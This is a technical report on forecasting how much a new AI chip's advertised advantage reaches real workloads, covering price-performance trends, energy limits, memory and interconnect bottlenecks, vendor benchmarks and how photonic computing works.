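| First neural networks on GPUs, 2005 | AlexNet, 2012 | 7 years |
| CUDA, 2007 | The MNIST record, 2010 | 3 years |
| CUDA, 2007 | AlexNet, 2012 | 5 years |
| Start of the TPU project, 2013 | TPUs in Google's data centres, 2015 | 15 months |

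Google spent the 15 months designing and building the TPU. It could use the chips almost as soon as they were installed, because it already had trained models and millions of users. Its engineers had also made the TPU's software compatible with programs written for CPUs and GPUs. Early users of GPUs had none of these advantages. They had to write the software, find the right kind of network and persuade their colleagues that the work was worth doing.

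Fifteen months is also unusually quick. Hooker writes that a new chip typically takes two to three years and 30 to 80 million dollars to develop. She estimates 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials.

The example chip ships in three years. If it runs existing models with existing software, as the TPU did, buyers could benefit within months of delivery, a little over three years from now. If it needs new software and new kinds of model, the three to five years that followed CUDA are a better guide, and the effect would come six to eight years from now.

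Both dates apply only if the chip succeeds. GPUs and TPUs are famous because they worked, and a fair reference class would also include the neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s, which never had a comparable effect. The two successes show that a new chip can change AI within a few years, but not how likely the next one is to do so, and a forecaster who uses only these two cases will be too optimistic.

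## How fast ordinary chips improve, and what a new one must beat

The example chip ships in three years, when it will have to compete with chips that are better than today's. How much of its tenfold advantage remains by then depends on how fast ordinary chips improve. That rate is hard to estimate because chipmakers keep changing the number format in which they quote speeds, large buyers negotiate prices privately, and the gains come in bursts.

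### Price-performance since 2023

Epoch AI's latest measurement covers 24 AI chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, it adds up the computing performance of all the chips sold and divides by the money buyers spent on them:

$$\text{price-performance} = \frac{\sum_i P_i\, n_i}{\sum_i c_i\, n_i}$$

where *P* is the performance of each model of chip, *c* is its price and *n* is the number sold. Each model counts in proportion to the spending on it, so an excellent chip that few people buy hardly affects the result.

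Adjusted for inflation, price-performance rose by about 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent), which doubles it every 1.7 years. Growth was only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024. Price-performance then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 GPU generation. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia's older H100 and H200 accounted for 71 percent of the spending in the data. By the end of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79 percent.

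The three years therefore contain only one big changeover. The confidence interval shows how well a steady growth rate fits these 12 quarters, but a forecaster can't use it to predict whether the next generation will bring as large a step.

A longer comparison gives some support for this rate. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also an improvement of 49 percent a year, though the comparison covers only two chips from one company.

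### What the measure counts

Epoch AI defines performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second gets the same score as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. This removes most of the gain from using shorter numbers.

The P100 performs about 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The B300, a 2025 GPU from the same generation as the GB300, performs about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Raw speed increased 700-fold between the two chips, but the score increased only about 180-fold.

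Some of the gain from shorter numbers still shows up in the score. The B300 is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, rather than twice as fast, because Nvidia designed it to favour the shorter format. It scores 56,000 at 4 bits and 36,000 at 8 bits, so a buyer whose model needs 8 bits gets about a third less performance than the higher score suggests.

The speeds are still peaks from specification sheets, and the prices aren't directly comparable. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses the market price, which includes Nvidia's profit. For Google's and Amazon's chips, which were built mainly for the companies' own data centres, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturers. By the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times, and Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times. Some of the gap between the GB300 and the other two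 is Nvidia's margin, and an outside customer would probably pay more for a TPU than Google does.

These differences make "ten times today's operations per dollar" ambiguous. If the example chip's maker means ten times an H100, the chip delivers 4.3 times as many operations per dollar as a GB300, but only 1.7 times as many as a TPU v6e at Google's cost. The calculations below assume the more generous reading, ten times what the average dollar spent on AI chips buys today.

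### The longer record

Three older or broader datasets help to check the 49 percent figure. The most thorough is in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which covers 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Speed at 16 bits grew by 62 percent a year and launch prices by 15 percent, so speed per dollar grew by 41 percent. The per-dollar figure excludes about a third of the GPUs, for which the researchers found no reliable price, and it is not adjusted for inflation. Without an inflation adjustment, Epoch AI's rate would be 45 percent, so the two estimates are close.

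Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, improved much more slowly. Bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 8 percent a year, or about 25 percent over three years. If a new chip took three years to launch and offered ten times today's memory bandwidth per dollar, it would still be about eight times ahead of ordinary chips. That could make it more valuable than a chip with ten times the arithmetic.

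Epoch AI's earlier studies measured 32-bit operations per dollar. The 2022 study found that this figure doubled every 2.5 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. For the GPUs that AI researchers used, it doubled every 2.1 years, but part of that faster growth may have come from researchers choosing better GPUs over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) also found a doubling time of 2.1 years, using a different set of AI chips.

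The largest change of the period is missing from both of these trends. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits built to multiply small matrices, and AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. In its small sample, the average speedup was about 8 times, and the H100 reached 15. Since 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, a tenfold gain equals almost eight years of ordinary progress. Extending the 32-bit trend from 2016 would have missed this gain. But developers can make the switch only once, so a trend fitted across it will overstate future growth.

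### Gains that can recur and gains that run out

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2024), reports that inference on a single Nvidia GPU became about 5,000 times faster in 12 years, and he breaks the gain down by cause. His factors for these causes multiply to 4,800 if we take the higher figure where he gives two.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Prospects |
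|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | Nearly exhausted |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | Mostly exhausted |
| Smaller, better transistors | 3 | Can continue, with growing difficulty |
| Skipping zeros in the model | 2 | Some room, if models tolerate it |
| More chip area | 2 | Can continue, but costs more |

Using fewer bits per number gave the largest gain but has the least room for further improvement. Engineers can halve 4-bit numbers only twice before reaching a single bit, and models would probably become unusable before then.

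The second gain came largely from tensor cores. A GPU spends energy fetching and decoding every instruction before it does any arithmetic. Dally estimates that for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, this overhead takes 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. The first tensor cores multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices with one instruction. That takes 64 multiplications and additions, so the overhead fell to about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic. Removing the remaining overhead would save less than a fifth of the total energy.

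Smaller transistors contributed little. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes an earlier breakdown in which they accounted for a factor of only 2.5 in a 1,000-fold gain over a decade. A contribution of a factor of 3 in 12 years is about 10 percent a year, which is too pessimistic as a forecast because the categories overlap. For example, denser chips provided the space for tensor cores. Epoch AI found that the number of transistors on AI chips doubled every 2.9 years. Dally expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, more skipping of zeros and less movement of data, but gives no date for it.

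Nvidia's best-known growth figure mixes lasting and one-off gains. "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes a 1,000-fold gain between 2016 and 2024, or 138 percent a year. The comparison starts with 16-bit arithmetic and ends with 4-bit arithmetic that skips zeros. The shorter numbers account for a factor of about four and the skipped zeros for another two. Without them, the gain is around 130-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the law cannot be used to predict future gains, since numbers cannot keep getting shorter.

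### How far conventional chips can go

Energy sets a more basic limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how many operations a chip made with CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, could ever perform per joule. Almost all the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

$$E = N\,(Q + C L V^2)$$

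where *E* is the energy for one operation, *N* is the number of transistors that switch (each charging one wire), *Q* is the heat from one switch, *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire, *L* is the average length of a wire and *V* is the voltage. Because the voltage is squared, halving it cuts the wires' energy to a quarter. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues consider anything below 0.1 volts unrealistic because correcting the errors would cost more than the lower voltage saved.

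The estimate comes from drawing each quantity at random, many times, from a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation. The central result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what an H100 achieves. The result is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

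Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit energy efficiency of the best GPUs grew by 55 percent a year. At that pace, chips would improve 200-fold and reach the limit around 2034, 12 years after the H100 came out. At the three-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for 32-bit arithmetic, they would take 23 years, until around 2045. Transistor size may become a problem near the early end of that range, since Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* concludes that improving GPUs will become significantly harder around the mid-2030s, as transistors become too small to shrink further.

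*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic, putting the floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. An H100 uses about 700 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, so only a sevenfold gain would remain. But Ho and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic in a modern chip uses only about 150 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, and that moving data accounts for much of the rest. The 100-femtojoule figure therefore looks more like a description of current engineering than a physical limit.

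The energy limit also restricts how much money a cheaper chip can save. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If a new chip did the same work for a tenth of the purchase price but used just as much electricity, the total would fall from $33,000 to $6,000, a factor of 5.5 rather than ten. If the chip were free, the total would fall by a factor of 11.

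The estimate applies to digital chips that compute with electric charge and lose the energy as heat. It leaves out analog computing and optical connections, so a photonic chip could in principle exceed it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the total room for improvement at about a millionfold if chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

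### The moving target

None of these limits is likely to stop ordinary chips within three years. If they keep improving at 49 percent a year, the example chip's lead at launch will be

$$\frac{10}{1.49^3} = \frac{10}{3.3} \approx 3.0$$

To a buyer in three years, the chip would be about three times as good as the alternatives. The table shows the results for other growth rates.

| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Ordinary chips after three years | Example chip's lead |
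|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 33% | 2.3× | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025, low end of the interval | 36% | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Epoch AI, AI chips, 2010–2023, 32-bit | 39% | 2.7× | 3.7× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025, 16-bit | 41% | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025, main estimate | 49% | 3.3× | 3.0× |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025, high end of the interval | 66% | 4.6× | 2.2× |
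| Huang's law, 2016–2024, mixed formats | 138% | 13.5× | 0.7× |

The estimates agree fairly well, except for Huang's law, under which the example chip would be obsolete on arrival. A lead of two to four times is a reasonable forecast. The slower rates deserve some weight because several past gains cannot recur, but the most recent data, which cover only chips that already had tensor cores, show no slowdown up to the end of 2025.

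When ordinary chips improve in steps, a new chip's lead depends heavily on its launch date. Suppose a new generation of ordinary chips arrives every two years and is 2.2 times as good as the last, which averages 49 percent a year. One or two generations could arrive over the next three years. The example chip would launch with a 4.5-fold lead after one, but only a 2.0-fold lead after two. If ordinary chips instead improved at a steady 49 percent a year, shipping a year late would cut the lead from 3.0-fold to 2.0-fold, and ordinary chips would catch up 5.8 years from now. Nvidia's high margins would also let it respond to a serious rival by cutting prices.

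The choice of comparison chip can matter as much as the growth rate. If the maker's "ten times" is relative to an H100, the GB300 already improves on that baseline by a factor of 2.3. Three more years of growth from the GB300's level would reduce the new chip's lead to a factor of just 1.3.

The makers of ordinary chips also advertise tenfold gains. In July 2026, Nvidia announced that racks of its next generation, Vera Rubin, produce tokens at about a tenth of the cost of GB200 racks, according to *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026). A month later, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, put the cost at a thirty-fifth of the GB300's for AI agents that write code. The GB300 is better than the GB200, so the larger gain over it probably reflects a more favourable test. Neither figure measures peak operations per dollar, so neither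 belongs in the formula above. But if the maker of the example chip also quotes the cost of tokens, that chip should be compared with Vera Rubin, and its tenfold lead over Blackwell might already be gone.

Fast progress in ordinary chips has held back specialised ones before. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* models a buyer who can either pay extra for a specialised chip or spend the same money on a series of steadily improving CPUs. When CPUs improved by 48 percent a year, at the height of Moore's law, a specialised chip 100 times as fast paid off only if its maker could sell about 83,000 of them. A chip twice as fast needed sales of about a million. From 2008 to 2013 CPUs improved by only 8 percent a year, and the thresholds fell to 15,000 for the faster chip and 81,000 for the slower one.

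GPUs became the main hardware for neural networks during those slow years. The example chip's competitors are improving about as fast as CPUs did when they were improving fastest, but its potential market is also much larger. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's data.

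## How much of an advertised gain reaches a real workload

When the example chip ships, it will do about three times as much arithmetic per dollar as its rivals. But a real job also involves fetching data from memory, passing results between chips and running the software that prepares the work, and the new chip may do none of that more cheaply. To estimate the gain on a whole job, a forecaster picks a specific job, divides its cost among arithmetic and these other parts, works out what each part would cost on the new chip, and adds up those costs.

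### Amdahl's law

The adding-up has a standard formula, known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

where *S* is the improvement in the whole job, *p* is the share of the present cost that lies in the part that improves, and *s* is the improvement in that part. Engineers usually apply it to time, but it works equally well for money.

Suppose 80 percent of a job's cost is in operations that the example chip does 3.02 times better, its unrounded lead at launch. Those operations then cost 0.80/3.02, or 0.265, of the original total. The rest still costs 0.20, so the new total is 0.465 and the whole job improves about 2.15-fold. Even if the chip did those operations for free, the job would improve only fivefold.

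| Share of cost that improves | Gain with a 3.02-fold lead | Gain with a tenfold lead | Gain if that part were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 2.15× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 2.7× | 6.9× | 20× |

The 80 percent has to be arithmetic's share of the bill when the new chip launches, measured on the rival chips of that time. If it is today's share and the other costs don't change, three years of progress in ordinary chips will reduce that share to about 55 percent by launch. The example chip would then improve the job only 1.6-fold.

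### Arithmetic or memory

A chip can work on a number only after fetching it from memory, so either arithmetic or fetching can hold it back. The roofline model shows which. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) gives it as

$$P = \min(P_{\text{peak}},\; I \times B)$$

where *P* is the speed the chip can reach, *P*<sub>peak</sub> is its peak speed, *B* is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and *I* is the number of operations the job performs for each byte it fetches. On a graph, the speed rises with *I* and then goes flat, like a roof. Take a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and a bandwidth of 3 × 10¹² bytes a second, roughly the figures for an H100. It needs about 333 operations per byte to stay busy. On a job with fewer, memory sets the pace and faster arithmetic adds nothing.

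Language models do both kinds of work. When a model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens together, so it uses each parameter many times per fetch. When the model writes an answer, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token. This second stage is called decoding, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that it performs one or two operations per byte. At that rate, the chip above would run at less than 1 percent of its peak. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decoding in the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading the prompt.

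The earlier estimate of a fifth of a second for a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters covers only the arithmetic. At 16 bits each, the parameters fill 200 gigabytes, and reading them once for each token takes 67 seconds in total, assuming the chip can hold them all. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth would still take 67 seconds.

Companies avoid most of this waste by batching, which means answering many users at once so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each of them. With about 333 users, the arithmetic would catch up with the memory. Unfortunately, each user also needs a separate store of intermediate results for the conversation so far, called the KV cache. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives its size in bytes as

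$$K = 2 \times n_{\text{layers}} \times n_{\text{heads}} \times d \times T \times 2$$

where *T* is the length of the conversation in tokens, *n*<sub>heads</sub> is the number of parallel sets of results in each layer, and *d* is how many numbers each set holds per token. The first 2 is there because the model stores two kinds of result, keys and values, and the last is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. If the model has 80 layers and 8 sets of 128 numbers, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 33 gigabytes.

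The chip has to read the parameters and the cache for every token, so a single conversation of that length gets at most 13 tokens a second. Users served together can share each read of the parameters, but each one adds another 33 gigabytes of cache to read. The total therefore can't exceed about 91 tokens a second, however many users there are. That is a sevenfold gain over a single user, while short conversations would allow a gain of several hundredfold. AI agents run into this limit constantly, because everything they have read and written so far becomes input to their next step.

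Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so it limits a larger share of decoding on Nvidia's H100 than on the older A100. If the maker of the example chip has improved only its arithmetic speed, buyers who mainly run long conversations may see almost no gain.

### Utilisation, links and software

Training handles many tokens at once, so arithmetic matters more there. Even so, training runs fall well short of peak speed. Utilisation is the share they achieve:

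$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{\text{operations the model needs}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{time}}$$

A thousand of the chips above, running at full speed, would complete a 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run in two weeks. If the run takes five weeks, utilisation is 40 percent. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3.1 model. If a new chip has three times its rival's peak speed per dollar but reaches only 25 percent utilisation, compared with the rival's 40 percent, its actual speed per dollar is about 1.9 times the rival's.

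Links between chips account for some of the loss. Large models run on many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Engineers try to send data while the chips are still calculating, and Nvidia credits this overlap for part of its record training times. But the overlap hides the communication time only as long as the calculation takes longer. If a step needs 10 milliseconds of arithmetic and 6 of communication, and the two run at the same time, the step takes 10 milliseconds. Making the arithmetic three times as fast cuts the step only to 6 milliseconds, because the chips now have to wait for the links, so the step runs about 1.7 times as fast.

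Missing software can reduce the gain more than slow links do. A new chip usually comes with a compiler, a program that translates the model into the chip's own instructions. If the compiler cannot handle an operation, that operation may run on an ordinary processor instead. If the work that took up 95 percent of a job's time runs three times as fast on the new chip, but the rest takes 20 times as long, the whole job takes 0.95/3 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.32, times as long as before.

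### Why capacity for AI agents grew faster than raw compute

The delivered gain can also be larger than the advertised one, although every correction so far has reduced it. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Li estimated how much agent work all the AI chips sold to date could do. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' combined 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw speed could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

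The estimate combines sales data with an index of what each type of chip can do. The index, from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that on the agent workloads in Li's model, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

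That gap explains how the two totals could grow at such different rates. If the world had 100 H100s and 10 GB300s, and buyers added 20 more GB300s, total raw speed would rise 1.4-fold, from the equivalent of 125 H100s to 175. Agent capacity would rise 2.4-fold, from the equivalent of 350 H100s to 850.

Better memory can help a chip with 2.5 times the arithmetic achieve a 25-fold gain. Suppose a group of chips has 300 gigabytes of memory. The 200-gigabyte model leaves room for three of the long conversations described above. A group with 600 gigabytes has room for twelve. If bandwidth also doubles, each user still gets tokens at the same speed, so doubling both memory capacity and bandwidth quadruples the total output.

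Better links between chips help in a similar way, because they let a larger group of chips share one copy of the model. In Li's index, GB300s in linked groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of B300s in groups of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon.

Li's figures are modelled estimates and would change with the mix of work. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that long agent conversations strain memory capacity in ways that tests with single requests of fixed length do not. The gap between the GB300 and the H100 could be much smaller on short requests.

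Nexithon Technologies also describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, which suggests that real systems do depend this heavily on memory. The test ran 512 coding-agent sessions at a time on eight B300 GPUs for eight hours. With only the GPUs' own memory, 60 percent of the prompt processing repeated work the system had done earlier in the session. Adding shared flash storage to keep the earlier results raised output 3.7-fold with the same GPUs. WEKA sells such storage, so the test probably shows it at its best.

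The estimate of 2.15 for the example chip assumes that memory, links and everything else outside the arithmetic cost the same as on rival chips. If the maker has also improved the memory, the gain on agent work could exceed the threefold lead in arithmetic. If the chip has less memory per dollar than its rivals, 2.15 is too high.

### Two chip generations on the same test

MLPerf is a set of standard tests from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. In the September 2025 round, Nvidia compared how Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and Blackwell Ultra chips (the GB300's generation) ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the offline test, all requests are available from the start, while in the server test they arrive over time and need prompt answers.

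| Test | Hopper, tokens per second per GPU | Blackwell Ultra, tokens per second per GPU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1,253 | 5,842 | 4.7× |
| Server | 556 | 2,907 | 5.2× |

MLCommons did not verify the Hopper figures. If they are right, the measured gain of 4.7 times per chip is about twice the 2.5-fold increase in 8-bit speed. But Blackwell Ultra is 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, and Hopper chips have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The measured gain falls well short of the resulting 7.8-fold increase in peak speed. If the newer chip costs 1.7 times as much, the gain per dollar is 2.8 times.

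The newer chip kept getting faster after the test as its software improved. The Decoder reports that in a later round, 288 GB300 GPUs produced about 2.49 million tokens a second on the offline test. That is about 8,600 per GPU, almost 50 percent more than in September 2025. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports software gains of up to 1.6-fold in the next round, in September 2026. A newcomer with a threefold lead could lose half of that lead after a year of such improvements, unless its own software improved as quickly.

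Training results vary too. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the AI company Cohere trained three times as fast on GB200s, while Higgsfield, which makes video tools, cut its training time by 30 percent on Blackwell chips, making training about 1.4 times as fast. Typical gains may be lower, since Nvidia chose which customers to mention.

### What to check in a vendor's claim

1. Which workload? Koparkar gives Nvidia's Vera Rubin system up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on coding agents, but its best gain in total output on MLPerf was 3.7-fold. The number of simultaneous users matters as well. In a November 2026 test that Nexithon Technologies cites, a Vera Rubin system produced about 49,000 tokens a second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, but each user got only 32 and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first. With five requests, each user got 161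 tokens a second and the system produced only 804. A more useful figure is how many users a system can serve at an acceptable speed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now measures this for coding agents, per megawatt of power.

2. What precision? Both chips should run the same model at a precision that keeps its answers equally good. Otherwise the vendor may be counting shorter numbers as a better chip.

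3. The whole system or the chip alone? Suppose that each $30,000 chip needs $20,000 of networking, cooling and other equipment. A new chip that does the same work for $10,000 lowers the total from $50,000 to $30,000, a gain of 1.7 instead of three. For a photonic chip, the system also includes the lasers and the converters between light and electricity.

4. Compared with which rival, and who ran the test? In August 2026 OpenAI reported that its Jalapeno chip beat the GB300 on power efficiency and response speed. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, points out, the GB300 was already a superseded product. The example chip's proper rival is the best system on sale in three years, running software that engineers have had time to tune.

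## What photonic chips can deliver

A buyer considering a photonic chip should first check whether it is an optical interconnect or an optical processor. An interconnect uses light to carry data between electronic chips, which still do all the arithmetic, while an optical processor uses light to do part of the arithmetic. Data centres already depend on optical interconnects. Optical processors have only recently left the laboratory, and most of the figures people quote for them come from simulations or from the companies that make them.

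### Light that moves data

Electrical signals slow down in long wires because a wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length. Engineers can restore the signal with repeaters, but these take up space and power. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that light in a chip's waveguides, the channels that guide it, travels at 0.3 to 0.5 times its speed in a vacuum, about as fast as a signal in a good electrical line. But light's delay grows only in proportion to distance, and many wavelengths can share one waveguide with very little interference.

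Data centres have long used optical fibre between racks, and suppliers are now bringing light into the chip package, next to the processor. The American company Lightmatter announced one such product, the Passage M1000, in 2025. It carries 114 terabits per second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. That is about 14 trillion bytes per second, more than four times the rate at which an H100 can read from its memory. Lightmatter has also built a processor that calculates with light, but the company's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) presents it as a "look-ahead" and says the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips.

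Optical links are worth most to buyers whose chips already calculate quickly. In the earlier example of a training step limited by its links, tripling the speed of the arithmetic made the step only 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the links as well would make the step three times as fast as it was originally.

News reports often confuse using light to connect chips with using light to calculate. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Peking University system that links standard electronic chips with light and runs specific algorithms on them. Because the electronic chips do the calculating, the hundredfold gain is not evidence about calculating with light.

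### How light multiplies a matrix by a vector

For one set of inputs, the matrix multiplication that makes up most of a neural network's work is

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

where *x* stands for the inputs, *W* for the weights and *y* for the outputs. A simple optical processor does this in six steps:

1. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input into a voltage.
2. A modulator uses the voltage to set the brightness of a beam, so an input of 0.8 becomes a beam at 80 percent of full brightness.
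3. Optical parts split each beam into copies, one for each row of the matrix.
4. Each copy passes through an element that lets through a fraction of the light equal to one weight.
5. All the beams of a row land on the same detector, whose current depends on the total light.
6. An analog-to-digital converter measures the current and produces a digital number.

With inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 and weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the detector receives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the correct result for that row.

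In *Optical Transformers*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested optical multiplication using the display of a 2016 Google Pixel phone, a liquid-crystal modulator and a scientific camera. They ran about 10,000 rows of multiplications from a small language model, one at a time, and added up the camera's pixel values digitally. The errors were a few percent. A simulated model with errors of that size predicted text almost as well as one without them.

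The electronics at either end use nearly all the energy, because splitting the beams, dimming them and adding them up takes almost none. A matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns needs *d* conversions on the way in and *d* on the way out, but performs *d*² multiplications, so the energy per multiplication falls in proportion to 1/*d*. A digital chip doesn't get this saving because it uses energy for each multiplication separately.

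Photons arrive at random, so when a detector should receive *N* of them on average, the actual count is typically off by about √*N*. Reading a result to 8 bits, which means to about one part in 255, therefore takes roughly 255² (65,000) photons. That number is the same whether the result is a sum of a hundred products or ten thousand, as long as the numbers have a similar spread.

### Meshes, rings and crossbars

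Engineers have put this idea on chips in several ways, which differ mainly in how they store the weights.

An interferometer mesh stores them as delays. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits light in two, delays one part slightly and recombines them, and the delay determines how much light leaves by each of its two exits. If light waves with amplitudes *a* and *b* enter, the device can send out *a* cos θ − *b* sin θ and *a* sin θ + *b* cos θ, where the delay sets θ. That is a rotation, and a mesh of interferometers combines many small rotations into a large one. Any real matrix is a product of two rotations (possibly with reflections) and a rescaling:

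$$M = U\,\Sigma\,V^{T}$$

So the chip needs one mesh for *V*ᵀ, a row of attenuators for Σ and another mesh for *U*. A 128-by-128 matrix needs 16,384 settings, one per element. Calculating these settings is slow. Zhu and colleagues report that it takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for a matrix of only 12 by 12. A 5 GHz optical chip could run 7.5 million steps in that time.

A weight bank uses ring resonators, which are tiny loops of waveguide beside a straight waveguide. Each ring removes light of one wavelength, and tuning the ring changes how much it removes. Every input travels on its own wavelength, each ring applies one weight, and a detector adds up the light at all wavelengths. The rings take up little space but need precise tuning, so designers prefer to set the weights once and use them many times.

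In a time-multiplexed crossbar, fast modulators encode both matrices in light, so both can change at every step. Beams for one matrix travel along the rows, beams for the other travel along the columns, and they meet at the crossings. When beams with amplitudes *a* and *b* combine, one output has a brightness proportional to (*a* + *b*)² and the other to (*a* − *b*)². Their difference is proportional to *ab*, so a pair of detectors can measure the product, including its sign.

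### Where the advantage goes

The component figures from Anderson and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how wide an optical core must be to match a GPU's energy efficiency. Reading an 8-bit input from nearby memory, converting it at 5-bit precision and modulating the light takes about 12.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Amplifying, converting and storing an output takes about 8. If the weights stay in place, a core with *d* inputs and *d* outputs therefore uses about 20.4/*d* picojoules for each multiplication and addition. Anderson and colleagues assume 0.3 picojoules for Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, and call that generous to the GPU.

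| Rows and columns handled at once | Energy per multiplication and addition | Advantage over 300 femtojoules |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,550 femtojoules | 0.12× |
| 128 | 160 femtojoules | 1.9× |
| 1,024 | 20 femtojoules | 15× |
| 10,000 | 2 femtojoules | 147× |

Below about 68 rows and columns, this kind of optical core loses to the GPU.

Precision changes the result a great deal. The power a converter uses is roughly

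$$P = F \cdot 2^{b} \cdot f$$

where *b* is the number of bits, *f* is the number of conversions per second and *F* is a constant that describes how good the converter is. Each extra bit doubles the power, so 8 bits cost 16 times as much as 4. The table assumes 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs. With 8 bits for both, the 128-wide core would use about 730 femtojoules, more than twice as much as the GPU. In the simulations of Zhu and colleagues, converting between electricity and light used more energy than the laser or the movement of data at every setting they tried.

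Photonic chips also lose some of the light that passes through them. Every 10 decibels of loss means the laser has to be ten times as powerful. *Building next-generation deep learning hardware using photonic computing* (Demirkiran, 2024) considers a fast type of modulator that loses 1.2 decibels. One per beam is tolerable, but in a 128-wide mesh the light passes through 257 interferometers. If each lost 1.2 decibels, the total would be 308 decibels, which no laser could make up for. Demirkiran's design therefore uses interferometers that lose less light but take a few nanoseconds to adjust.

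Negative numbers cause trouble in designs that encode values as brightness, since light can't be darker than dark. Such a chip splits each matrix into a positive and a negative part and calculates

$$(W_+ - W_-)(X_+ - X_-) = W_+X_+ - W_+X_- - W_-X_+ + W_-X_-$$

That makes four multiplications instead of one. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this increases the hardware and energy needed by a factor of two to four or more.

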